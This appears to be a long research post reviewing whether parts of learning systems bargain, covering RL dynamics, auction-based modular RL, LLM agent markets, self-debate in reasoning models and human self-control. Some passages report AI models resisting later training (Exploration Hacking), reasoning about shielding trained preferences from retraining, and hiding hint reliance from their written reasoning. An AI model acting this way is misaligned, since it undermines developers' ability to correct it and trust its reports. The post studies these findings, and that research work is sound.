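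Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out what this difference does in a very small problem. A network faces two situations and has two actions, and each situation rewards a different action. One of its weights affects both situations, so a change that helps in one tends to hurt in the other. If p and q are the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two situations, reinforcement learning changes them at the rates

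dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² − p(1 − p)q(1 − q)

dq/dt = 2q²(1 − q)² − p(1 − p)q(1 − q)

Suppose p is 0.5 and q is 0.1. p rises at a rate of about 0.10, while q falls at about 0.006. The network gets worse in the second situation, even though it earns the same reward for a correct choice there. If it were trained on the correct answers instead, p would rise at 0.025 and q at about 0.12, so the weaker skill would catch up. With reinforcement learning, the network chooses correctly in the second situation only one time in ten, and it learns nothing from the other nine attempts.

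Success therefore brings more opportunities to learn. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the rate for an agent that mixes several policies, or ways of behaving, with weights that come from a softmax. The score behind each policy's weight changes at the rate

w_i (r_i − R)

where w_i is the policy's present weight, r_i is its reward and R is the average reward of the mixture. Suppose one policy earns 1 and the other earns 0.5. When the better policy has a weight of 1%, its score rises at about 0.005. When it has a weight of 50%, its score rises at 0.125, about 25 times as fast. The formula closely resembles the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theorists use to describe how successful types spread through a population. The types in that equation don't have to choose anything.

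Language models show the same tendency. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on several sets of worked maths solutions, each with a recognisable format, and then rewarded them for correct answers. One format usually displaced the others within a single pass through the training problems. A model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in one format and 28% in another, called TinyGSM, and switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. In most runs, the most accurate format took over. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the initially more common format in pretraining, that format took over instead, although TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start. This model ended up less accurate overall than the one that switched to TinyGSM.

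*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar result for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, and two related algorithms. Once a strategy has an advantage, these algorithms make it more likely, which makes the other strategies less likely and eventually concentrates the model on one strategy.

A model can keep both strategies after reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a language model to solve arithmetic puzzles in two ways, working forwards from the starting number or backwards from the result. The model first chose between the methods at random and got about 80% of the puzzles right. After reinforcement learning, it used the forward method on puzzles that asked for the result and the backward method on those that asked for the starting number, and got at least 95% of each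 kind right.

Each method earns more reward than the other on one kind of puzzle, so reinforcement can favor the better method for each kind separately. The earlier bargain over left and right was similar, except that it had to link two situations.

Reinforcement learning may sometimes begin before a model has any finished strategies that could compete. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies appear, but *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that a model built new ones from short procedures it had learned in pretraining.

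In all these cases, one reward signal scores the whole network, so the components have no separate stakes, unlike modules that designers reward individually. A component can affect the data and grow as a result without acting for the sake of that growth. The stronger idea, that agent-like shards might deliberately deprive their rivals of reinforcement, requires a component whose influence on the data depends on a forecast of how training will change the component. Such a component should stop steering the agent towards experiences that would strengthen it if it could detect that its weights were frozen.

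None of these experiments found a component that does this. The closest evidence concerns whole models. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues trained language models to avoid certain high-reward behaviour, and some kept avoiding it during later reinforcement learning meant to bring it out. The researchers trained that strategy into the model as a whole, so the result doesn't show that one part of a network can learn to use training against another.

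## Networks built from modules that bid

Some designers build a system from modules and give each one its own reward. Each module bids for the right to act, pays if it wins and learns from its own profit. A bid here is a number that determines which module acts and how much money changes hands, whereas in shard theory it is only a learned push towards a plan. Systems like these are a likely place to find bargaining between the parts of one artificial agent, if it happens at all.

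### The bucket brigade and the Hayek machine

The idea began as an answer to the credit assignment problem. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, considered systems of many if–then rules, in which early rules create the conditions for later ones to earn the reward. Each rule has a strength and bids a fraction of it for the right to act. A winning rule gives its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. If a rule with a strength of 80 bids one eighth, its strength falls to 70 and the two rules that triggered it gain 5 each. It recovers the 10 only if it receives that much from later rules or the environment. Over repeated runs, the reward at the end of a chain reaches the rules at the start.

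In Holland's system, the rules active when a reward arrives share it equally. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, objected that a rule could profit just by being active at the right moment, even if its action did harm. Their system, a version of Baum's Hayek machine, auctions the whole world to one small program at a time. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward and sells the world at the next auction. Profitable programs produce mutated copies, and programs that lose their starting capital disappear.

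The system learned to copy stacks of 200 coloured blocks, while the competing methods managed at most eight. When Baum and Durdanovic picked each winner with a probability proportional to its bid, instead of always taking the highest bid, the system never got beyond six blocks.

In the Hayek machine, the program that owns the world can refuse to sell it by outbidding every other program. This costs the owner nothing, because it pays itself. A program can use this form of refusal simply by bidding what the world is worth to it.

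### Why an honest bid is best

In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues replaced the older auctions with a second-price, or Vickrey, auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose winning is worth 7, 5 and 2 to modules A, B and C, and each bids that amount. A wins, pays 5 and makes a profit of 2.

A can't do better by changing its bid. If it bids 10 or 6, it still wins and pays 5. If it bids 4, it loses and earns nothing. B can't do better either, because it would have to bid more than 7 to win, and it would then pay 7 for something worth 5.

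The same reasoning works for any set of bids. Let v be what winning is worth to a module and h the highest bid among the others. If h is less than v, any bid above h, including v, wins and earns v − h. If h is more than v, winning would lose the module h − v, and a bid of v avoids this. A bid of v is therefore at least as good as any other whatever h is, so the module doesn't need to predict h.

In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, A would do best to bid just over 5, so it would need to estimate B's bid.

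### How the modules trade and learn

In Chang and colleagues' system, a module has one fixed action, such as moving left or rotating an image, and a small neural network that produces its bids. Each step works as follows:

1. Every module observes the current state and makes a bid.
2. The highest bidder performs its action, which produces the next state.
3. The winner pays the second-highest bid. The payment counts as income for the module that won the previous auction, because that module produced the state now on sale.
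4. The winner keeps any reward from the environment, and receives a payment when the next auction sells the state it has produced.
5. The losers pay nothing and receive nothing.

A winner's profit is

r + γp′ − p

where r is the reward, p is the price it pays, p′ is the price in the next auction and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Ignoring the discount, a module that pays 5, gets no reward and sells the new state for 6 makes a profit of 1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts each module's bidding network to increase that module's own profit. It considers only the profit from the present step, since the next price already reflects what the new state is worth later on.

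The value of winning an auction now depends on later bids, so whether a module does best by bidding honestly depends on how the others bid. Chang and colleagues prove a weaker result, that it is a Nash equilibrium for every module to bid the total reward the system could expect if that module acted now and the best modules acted afterwards. No module can then gain by changing only its own bid, and the highest bidder is always the right module to act. Selfish bidding therefore produces the best overall behaviour, provided the modules reach this equilibrium.

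The modules might reach a different equilibrium. Suppose the winner pays the other module's bid, and winning is worth 1 to the first module and 2 to the second. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by bidding over 100, and it would then pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither module can gain by changing its bid, even though the one that values winning less acts every time.

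The remedy is to give every module a clone with the same action. If the first module's clone also bids 100, the winner pays 100 for something worth 1, so learning pushes both bids down. In the main experiments, a module and its clone shared a bidding network and differed only in the random draw that set each bid. Clones with separate networks performed about as well.

### What the experiments found

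The simplest experiment had a single step and four actions with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Modules with clones learned to bid closer to these values than modules that had no clones, used a first-price auction or were rewarded without having to pay, and they also chose the best actions.

The second experiment used a corridor of six positions, with a reward of 0.8 at the far end and a limit of 20 steps. The earlier modules could earn money only from later ones. Because bids were partly random, a module and its clone rarely bid the same amount. Chang and colleagues therefore had to choose which bid to use for each side of a payment, and they tried three versions.

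| Earlier winner receives | Next winner pays | Result with clones |
|---|---|---|
| Highest bid | Highest bid | Reward spread back along the corridor, but bids less accurate |
| Highest bid | Second-highest bid | Accurate bids overall, but "left" outbid "right" |
| Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Most accurate bids and fastest learning |

The middle version creates money. If the top two bids are 0.8 and 0.5, the earlier winner receives 0.8 while the next winner pays only 0.5. A module can then profit by producing a state that attracts high bids, even if that state leads away from the goal. Without clones, none of the versions found the best route, and bids fell almost to zero in the two that conserved money.

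A third experiment shows how honest bidding can produce a poor policy without clones. At one position, module 1 can stay put for a reward of 0.3, or module 0 can move to a second position for 0.5, from which module 1 can return for another 0.5. Going back and forth earns 0.5 per step, which is better than staying. But module 0 bids nothing at the second position, because its action there leads to a penalty. Module 1, the only other bidder, gets that position for free, so module 0 is paid nothing for reaching it. Moving is therefore worth 0.5 to module 0. Staying is worth 0.8 to module 1 before discounting, because it earns the 0.3 reward and then sells the first position again for 0.5. Module 1 wins every time, and the system stays where it is. With clones, module 1 has to pay for the second position, so module 0 earns more by moving there, and the system learned a better policy.

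Chang and colleagues also tried two larger tasks. In one, the modules chose among six rotations and shifts to straighten a handwritten digit for a classifier, with a reward of 1 if the classifier then recognised the digit. The average reward reached 0.933. In the other, the modules controlled three ready-made skills in a two-room maze, and the researchers then moved the reward from a green square to a blue one. The market adapted faster than a single network that chose among the same skills, and fewer of its weights changed. This suggests that giving each module its own profit can also keep the modules' learning separate, but the comparison averages only three runs, and Chang and colleagues call the analysis of the weights suggestive.

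### Bidding without bargaining

The design meets several requirements for a bargain. Each module has a stake because the learning rule rewards it for its own profit. Modules can communicate, though each can send only a single number. Payment is automatic, so a winning module cannot avoid paying.

These same features make much of bargaining unnecessary. The program collects the money, so payment doesn't depend on trust between modules. A module doesn't have to predict its rivals' bids, because its best bid doesn't depend on them. Its bid does reflect what later modules tend to pay, which is a kind of forecast, but forecasting a price isn't the same as negotiating one. No module can hold out for more, because the auction sets the price.

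There is also no disagreement outcome. The auction always picks a winner, and a losing module can't stop the winner from acting.

In the earlier choice between left and right, an auction gives the same result as an equally weighted sum. A second-price auction with honest bids always gives the item to whichever bidder values it most, and A has more to gain than B in both situations, so A wins both times. The Nash bargain gave B the second choice, but in the auction B gets nothing, and even A's payment goes to the module that acted before it.

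Changing the payoffs while keeping the weights fixed would not affect the choice either, because the system picks the highest bid and payments change bids only through training. Suppose losing modules now received 3 instead of nothing. For the module that bid 7, winning would then be worth only 4 more than losing, so further training should lower its bid to 4. Until then it would still bid 7, because its bidding network takes only the state as input.

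### What a deal would need

Bidders could do better by colluding. If B agreed to bid nothing against A's 7, A would pay only C's 2 and save 3. A could then give B half the saving, which would leave A with a profit of 3.5 instead of 2 and B with 1.5 instead of nothing. The module that had produced the state would receive 2 instead of 5 and learn to undervalue producing it.

To make this deal, A and B would need a way to exchange proposals before the auction and a way to pay each other outside it. They would also need to predict each other's bids, since the offer is worth making only if B would otherwise bid. And A would need a way to commit to paying B, because once the auction is over, A gains by keeping the whole 3.

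Repeated auctions could replace a binding promise. If A failed to pay, B could go back to bidding 5. But B would need a record of what A did, and both would have to take later profits into account. Chang and colleagues' modules have no such record and ignore later profits. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* added memory to another market, the Hayek machine. Rewarding modules for profits over many auctions would be a larger change, because the proof of honest bidding assumes that they ignore the future. The clones would then have the most to gain from a deal. When a module and its clone both bid 7, the winner pays 7 and makes no profit, but if one stayed out, the other would pay only 5.

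Bids can also fall without an agreement between bidders. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) tested bidders trained by Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning method, in repeated auctions. Their bids drifted down in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones, and the decline resembled tacit collusion.

Suppose the item is worth 1 to each of two bidders, both bid 0.2, and ties are broken at random. Each then earns 0.4 on average. In a second-price auction, any higher bid wins at a price of 0.2 and earns 0.8. In a first-price auction, a bid of 0.3 earns 0.7 but a bid of 0.7 earns only 0.3, so a learner that tries higher bids will often find them worse than bidding 0.2.

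The bidders became competitive even in first-price auctions when they received more information after each round. Extra information should help partners in a deal catch a cheat, so this suggests that the low bids came from how the bidders learned rather than from an agreement between them. The finding may also be narrow. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) points out that it comes entirely from Q-learning, while the main advertising platforms use quite different bidding systems.

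### Markets of language models

More recent markets use language models as the bidders. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built theirs from copies of one model with different instructions, such as to plan a solution or to check it. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, says these groups have 10 to 17 agents.

Each agent judges whether the current situation suits it. Among those that qualify, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the previous winner. A new agent gets a fixed bid slightly above its highest competitor's. If acting is worth 7 and the current winner bids 3, a newcomer can take over with a slightly higher bid and still make money. Later newcomers push the winning bid up towards 7. An agent that bids 8 loses 1 each time it wins and eventually goes bankrupt. The bids come to reflect what acting is worth, even though no agent chooses or adjusts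 its own. Qi and colleagues also let the language models set their own bids, but the fixed rule worked best.

On a set of maths problems, a group of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but its average was 43.9%. One unrestricted agent using the same model scored 51.9%. In a test on financial questions, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without auctions and 26.0% without replacing failed agents with new variants. Replacing failed agents therefore seems to have contributed more than bidding. The researchers switched off all payments during the final tests, so the auction only compared fixed numbers.

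Qi and colleagues also consider collusion, though only in theory. Payments between members of a cartel cancel out, so the cartel can survive as long as it doesn't lose money to agents outside it. Bankruptcy removes a single agent that bids too much, but it might not remove a group whose members support one another, and such a group could become a monopoly.

Other systems use "bid" more loosely. In *Agora* (2026), a bid is a weighted score that the program calculates from each agent's estimated chance of success and running cost. The program gives the task to the agent with the highest score.

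Language models can talk, remember and make promises, so they could meet conditions that Chang and colleagues' modules could not. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) notes that the earlier guarantees assume bidders consider only the current sale and have exact clones, and it experimentally tests a market of different models. *MarketBench* (2026) found that models judge their own chances of success poorly, which makes their bids unreliable. It predicts that such markets will need reputation and escrow, where a third party holds the payment until the work is done, both of which are ways to enforce commitments.

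### Ordinary training has no market

Chang and colleagues compare a network trained in the usual way, with one loss for all its parts, to a command economy, in which a single authority distributes all the wealth.

An ordinary network can still be described as a market. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, prove that for a common type of network, a market exists that performs exactly the same calculation. Each layer becomes a trader that buys the previous layer's output and sells its own. In the proof, only traders whose weights match the network's have money, so the market reproduces the network because no other trader can compete.

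They also find a closer connection between prices and gradients. If one more unit of an input lets a trader make three more units of output, and each sells for 2, the extra input is worth 6 to the trader. Backpropagation, the usual method of calculating gradients, multiplies in the same way. If raising one activation slightly raises the next by three times as much, and the loss falls by 2 per unit of the second activation, then it falls by 6 per unit of the first. Gradients therefore guide learning much as prices guide trade. But a trader keeps the difference between what it pays and what it receives, while a component of an ordinary network has no account in which to accumulate a profit.

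## Reasoning models that argue with themselves in text

Within one forward pass, the components of a network can exchange little information back and forth, because a later layer cannot send anything back to an earlier one. A language model gets around this limit by writing. It produces one token per forward pass and reads that token, along with the earlier text, on the next pass. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out their thinking before they answer, which may take thousands of passes on one problem. Some of this writing reads like an argument between several people.

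### Text as a channel and a record

The weights stay the same from one pass to the next while the text grows. Attention lets a layer use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but a result from the last layer can reach the first layer only as a written token.

The maze network had to treat a square the same way however the mouse had got there, but a language model's choices can depend on what its text already contains. Suppose the model faces the earlier choice between left and right, and the text includes the words "left this time, right next time". At the second choice, the model can give "right" a high probability if those words are there and a low one otherwise. One component could therefore give way now in return for a later concession, because the text would keep a record of the first. The text could also contain an offer, a refusal and a counter-offer.

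A bargain requires parties who want different things, as well as a channel and a record. The arguments in reasoning models' text are the obvious place to look for such parties.

### Counting the voices

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on 8,262 problems in logic, maths, science and following instructions. They paired each reasoning model with an ordinary one from the same base model, matching DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Two Llama models served as further comparisons.

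Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the reasoning and counted four behaviours:

- questions that the text goes on to answer;
- shifts to a different idea or approach;
- conflicts, which phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right" often signal;
- reconciliations, which combine conflicting views.

Kim and colleagues then compared the share of texts that showed each behaviour more than once, adjusting for the problem and the length of the text. DeepSeek-R1's share was higher than DeepSeek-V3's by 35 percentage points for answered questions, 21 for shifts and 19 for reconciliations. QwQ-32B's share was higher than its partner's by 46, 38 and 34 points for the same behaviours, and by 29 for conflicts. Gemini's counts agreed well with a human's on conflicts and less well on reconciliations.

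To find separate speakers in a text, the researchers had Gemini count the perspectives, fill in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each, and assign every part of the text to one of them. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini identified seven perspectives. One suggested alternatives, and another objected when these alternatives added ideas that weren't in the original. Perspectives differed more in agreeableness and neuroticism in the reasoning models' texts than in the ordinary models' texts, but less in conscientiousness. A review on the forum LessWrong, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, estimates from a chart that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per text and ordinary models 1.4.

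Kim and colleagues checked the method on 1,196 human debates after removing the speakers' names. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. It assigned 82% of tokens to the correct speaker in debates with two speakers and 69% in debates with four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this check doesn't show how often Gemini would mistake one writer who changes her mind for two people. According to the LessWrong review, the personality scores were less well validated than the other measures.

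### Steering the argument

Kim and colleagues next tried to make a model argue with itself more, to see whether its accuracy rose. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to something a person could recognise. They had 32,768 features for one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and chose feature 30939, which responds to words such as "Oh!" that mark surprise or realisation in conversation.

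The model then attempted 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers used the feature's direction as a steering vector at every token. Steering with a strength of 10 raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while a strength of −10 lowered it to 23.8%. Positive steering raised accuracy much more than steering along randomly chosen features did. It also increased all four conversational behaviours, along with others such as checking a result and going back after a dead end.

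The results give uneven support to the idea that conflict improves accuracy. After adjustment for length, the positive push added about 1.1 conflicts per text and accuracy rose by 27.7 points. The negative push removed about 1.3 conflicts, but accuracy fell by only 3.3 points. Perhaps the puzzles the model could already solve were easy enough to need no argument. Or the push may improve accuracy in some other way and produce the extra conflict as a side effect. As the LessWrong review points out, steering can't rule out a hidden process that produces both the conflict and the accuracy gain.

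*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Ma, Liang and colleagues collected features that respond more strongly to reasoning than to other text, then inserted a few words associated with those features into text without reasoning. This increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and data. They then used a language model to construct counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features, and none met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. A feature that detects the word "wait" might make a model write "wait" more often, and so change what it writes next, without representing reflection.

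Ma and colleagues did not test feature 30939. Kim and colleagues, who chose it by a different method, described it only as a marker of surprise. Still, a feature that prompts the model to write "Oh!" could change the course of its reasoning without a second speaker inside the network.

### What the training experiments found

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown puzzles by reinforcement learning. The reward was

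R = 0.9 × (correct answer) + 0.1 × (correct format)

where each bracket is either 1 or 0. The model earned nothing for conversation. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from nearly zero to about 58%, and answered questions and conflicts became more common. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined.

By step 120, Gemini identified two personas in the text, and the text used the word "we". Kim and colleagues interpret the "we" as recognition that the personas form a group, but people also use "we" when writing mathematics on their own.

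Reconciliation hardly increased during training. Kim and colleagues suggest that the approaches competed instead of forming an effective ensemble. If the voices had been learning to bargain, more of the exchanges would probably have ended in terms both could accept.

They also tested whether starting with examples of dialogue helps. Before reinforcement learning, one copy of the model learned from dialogues between two, three or four invented characters. Another learned from monologues about the same 600 problems, with the same correct answers. At step 40 of reinforcement learning, the dialogue copy solved about 38% of the puzzles and the monologue copy 28%. The gap was larger for another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, where the dialogue copy reached 40% at step 150 and the monologue copy about 18%.

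According to the LessWrong review, the two Qwen copies ended up almost equally accurate, so dialogue mainly helped that model learn faster. A copy that had learned from puzzle dialogues also learned more quickly to recognise false political headlines. But Kim and colleagues compared it with a model that had received no examples, so the benefit might come from any kind of worked example.

### Looking for the voices inside the model

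Kim and colleagues take no side on whether the texts are discussions among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The LessWrong review lists three possibilities that fit the data:

- The model may have learned that certain patterns of speech help with reasoning.
- It may contain representations of distinct reasoners that exchange ideas.
- It may combine hypotheses and strategies in a way that happens to produce text resembling a conversation.

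The closest thing to an independent test looks for the roles in a model's activations. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, studied four open models and eight roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier. For each role, they found a direction v in much the way that the maze researchers found the cheese vector, by comparing prompts that encouraged the role with prompts that discouraged it. They then measured how far the activations a at each token pointed that way:

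s = ⟨v, a⟩ / ‖v‖

Another language model labelled each paragraph of the reasoning with a role. If the text and the activations matched, the labelled role should have had one of the highest activation scores. Herrmann and colleagues used a measure that equals 1 if the labelled role always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. Rankings based on the activations got between 0.35 and 0.54, compared with 0.34 for random rankings. Ranking the roles by frequency got between 0.49 and 0.59, and the activations did better than this in only two of the four models.

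The role directions also did not clearly outperform random directions at predicting whether an answer would be correct. The eight directions overlapped so much that they amounted to only about two to four independent ones. These results provide little support for the roles having a separate basis in the network, but they don't rule it out, because similar prompts may account for some of the overlap and one paragraph can involve several roles at once. Herrmann and colleagues state that their term "polylogue" does not imply discrete agents or voices. A reader can find a sceptic and an optimist in a text, much as one can find Luigi and Waluigi in a pool of probability distributions, even if none of them corresponds to a circuit.

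### One reward for every voice

Even if each voice had its own circuit, it would need something to gain or lose separately from the others in order to bargain. In a Countdown puzzle, all the voices are working toward the same number. They disagree about how to reach it, like two people solving a crossword, and have no benefit to divide between them.

Training doesn't give the voices in a model's reasoning separate interests, because the model earns a single reward for the finished text. Suppose one voice tries to reach a target number with (30 − 25) × 4, which gives only 20, and a second voice objects and finds the correct expression. The first voice has no known weights of its own that would shrink because it lost the argument. Training can strengthen or weaken a habit, such as objecting to a doubtful step, but any of the voices may show that habit.

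The voices also lack a disagreement outcome. If they never agree, the model may still give an answer, or it may run out of space and receive no reward. Neither result makes one voice better able than another to hold out for different terms.

A written promise would not bind the voices in a model's reasoning. A model that has learned to write coherently will often follow a plan it wrote earlier, but it can also write "Wait" and drop the plan. The voice that loses by this cannot retaliate, because it appears only when the model writes it. If the program running the model deletes the reasoning before the next task, it also deletes the record of the promise. A model that does keep to a written plan may do so from a general habit of consistency, without any agreement between its parts.

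A model can write a negotiation between a buyer and a seller, with limits, threats and a final agreement. If the prompt changes what each character would get without a deal, the model may change the price. This could count as a bargain in the thin sense, with the characters' interests as the stakes. But it would be one network working out what two people would agree to. The same network writes both the offer and the acceptance, so neither character can stop the model from making it accept.

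### Two instances with opposed goals

Separate instances of a model, even with identical weights, can bargain in the ordinary sense. Suppose one instance sells a bicycle for an owner who values it at 80, and another acts for a buyer who values it at 120. Each has its own instructions and text, and they exchange only messages. Either can refuse an offer, and neither can write the other's reply. If they fail to agree, the owner keeps the bicycle.

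The disagreement outcome now affects the price. Nash's rule gives a price of 100, which maximises (p − 80)(120 − p). If someone else offers the seller 110, the rule gives 115. A researcher can add this offer to the seller's instructions, keep the weights fixed, and see whether the price rises.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of employees, with no human involved in individual trades. More capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones than weaker agents did. Greater skill could get a better price because the buyer and seller in each trade wanted different prices. The stakes were the employees', but each agent acted for only one employee.

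Researchers have also organised contests between such agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes one with more than 180,000 negotiations, in which participants wrote the agents' prompts and refined them over repeated attempts.

These cases differ because each instance pursues a different result and controls its own replies, not because the instances can keep secrets. In a single text, the "buyer" can read the lowest price that the "seller" would accept, but that alone wouldn't rule out bargaining, since Nash and Rubinstein both allow for fully informed parties. If two instances worked on one puzzle and shared the score, they would again have nothing to bargain over, even with separate texts.

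### Whether the writing causes the answer

The written exchange might also have no influence on the answer. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) calls a model's reasoning faithful if its procedure is correct and changing the reasoning would change the final answer. It cites several studies in which ordinary language models seemed to choose an answer first and then write a justification.

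Reasoning models can leave important influences out of the reasoning they write. According to earlier research cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), they acknowledge relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. An influence that never appears in the text could therefore decide the result of an apparent debate. The paper puts errors into the reasoning and measures their effect to examine whether the text constrains the answer. It links the causal role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task.

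*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models by removing individual steps from their written reasoning. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, between 74% and 88% were necessary on five of the six tasks, and one step alone was hardly ever enough to recover the answer. On the sixth, a set of medical questions, only 24% were. Writing out more reasoning doesn't guarantee that the steps matter. When Grok-4 judged the sentiment of a text in its reasoning mode, only 1.4% of its steps were necessary, less than in its ordinary mode.

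The evidence doesn't support a single verdict on all written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. One of the studies it reviews found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, but tested them with only one type of hint.

A model may need a step in its reasoning without needing the dialogue around it. For example, a text might contain the steps 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32, with an objection between the first two. If deleting "5 + 3 = 8" changes the answer but deleting the objection doesn't, the model needed that step but not the objection. Researchers could also make the second voice approve of a bad step instead of objecting to it, and check whether the model then keeps the step. Kim and colleagues' comparison of dialogues with monologues shows that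 the form of the examples can affect how quickly a model learns, but not that an exchange between voices determines the answer in any particular text.

### When the whole model is the strategist

Some models have reasoned in writing about protecting a trained preference from retraining. This resembles Udell's strategic shards more than the puzzle dialogues do, because it involves forecasting how training will change future behaviour. But the strategist appears to be the whole model, reasoning about what it will do later, and the other party is its developer. The reasoning contains no offer from one component to another, and no sign that a component is trying to keep its influence over the rest.

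A single component could still produce such reasoning, since the text may not reflect the computation behind it. Showing that parts of the network bargain would require finding a part whose influence depends on a forecast of how training will change that part. The same evidence would be needed to show that a shard manages its own reinforcement.

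## People who bargain with their later selves

Shard theorists take many of their examples from people, and one theory of self-control holds that people really do bargain with themselves. The psychiatrist George Ainslie set out the theory in *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001). He calls the process intertemporal bargaining, because the parties are the same person at different times. For example, a woman wants a drink this evening but will wish tomorrow that she had stayed sober. What she does tonight depends partly on what she expects to do on later evenings.

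### Why people change their minds as a reward gets closer

Ainslie starts from delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, gives the rule as

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, the delay is in days, and a person can have either 55 on a certain day or 100 the day after. Five days ahead, the 55 is worth 55/6, or 9.2, and the 100 is worth 100/7, or 14.3, so she plans to wait. When the day arrives, the 55 is worth its full 55 but the 100 is worth only 50, and she takes the smaller reward.

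This is called hyperbolic discounting. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay, so she would never change her mind. If each day halved the value, she would prefer the 55 both on the day, when the values are 55 and 50, and five days earlier, when they are 1.7 and 1.6.

A review of *Breakdown of Will* illustrates the problem with someone like the writer John Cheever, who plans in the morning to have a productive evening but by the afternoon would rather drink.

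### Schelling's egonomics

A person who expects to change her mind has a reason to restrict her later choices. Schelling had written about how people bind themselves when dealing with others, and he applied the idea to self-control in *Egonomics* (1978) and two later papers. He drew on his own experience of giving up smoking after several false starts.

*Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) describes some of the tactics people use to bargain with their later selves. Smokers destroy their cigarettes, then buy more when their resolve fails. A smoker might promise to pay a fine if her family catches her smoking, then invent reasons to travel alone. Schelling suggests that most addicts succeed only after repeated failures because they have to learn which loopholes to close.

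Binding oneself in this way isn't a bargain, because the later self gets nothing in return and has no terms to accept. It may not even take much foresight. In a 1974 experiment, Ainslie found that pigeons more often chose a larger, later reward in advance if doing so kept them from being offered a smaller, immediate one.

### How a lapse becomes a threat

Ainslie's main proposal is that people can also control themselves without any outside device. Suppose a person faces the choice between 55 and 100 once a week for three weeks, and she is now at the first choice. The table shows how much each pattern of choices she might expect is worth to her today.

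| Pattern | This week's reward | Next two rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait every time | 50 | 17.4 | 67.4 |
| Give in every time | 55 | 10.5 | 65.5 |
| Give in today, wait later | 55 | 17.4 | 72.4 |
| Wait today, give in later | 50 | 10.5 | 60.5 |

If she believes that she will make the same choice all three times, only the first two rows are possible, and waiting is worth more than giving in (67.4 versus 65.5). By giving in, she would gain 5 today but lose almost 7 in later rewards.

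That loss serves as a threat that nobody has to carry out. After a lapse, she no longer expects to wait in future, so waiting next week no longer seems to protect anything. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In the table, giving in today is worth 5 more for any given pattern of later choices. She is kept from giving in by the belief that her later choices depend on this one.

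The threat depends on how strongly she believes that a lapse today makes her less likely to wait later. With only two choices, giving in is worth more than waiting, 61.9 against 61.1, even if the choices are completely linked. With three, waiting today is worthwhile only if a lapse would lower her chance of waiting later by more than 73 percentage points. With ten weekly choices, 34 points are enough. The series also needs to have no obvious end. On the last occasion she has no later choices to protect, so she takes the 55. If she can foresee this, she loses her reason to wait on the earlier occasions too.

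The best pattern in the table is to give in today and wait later, so she has a strong incentive to find a reason why today doesn't count, such as its being New Year's Eve or her being on holiday. If the excuse is convincing, she gets the drink and still expects to stay sober. She loses that expectation if she can see that an equally good excuse will turn up next week.

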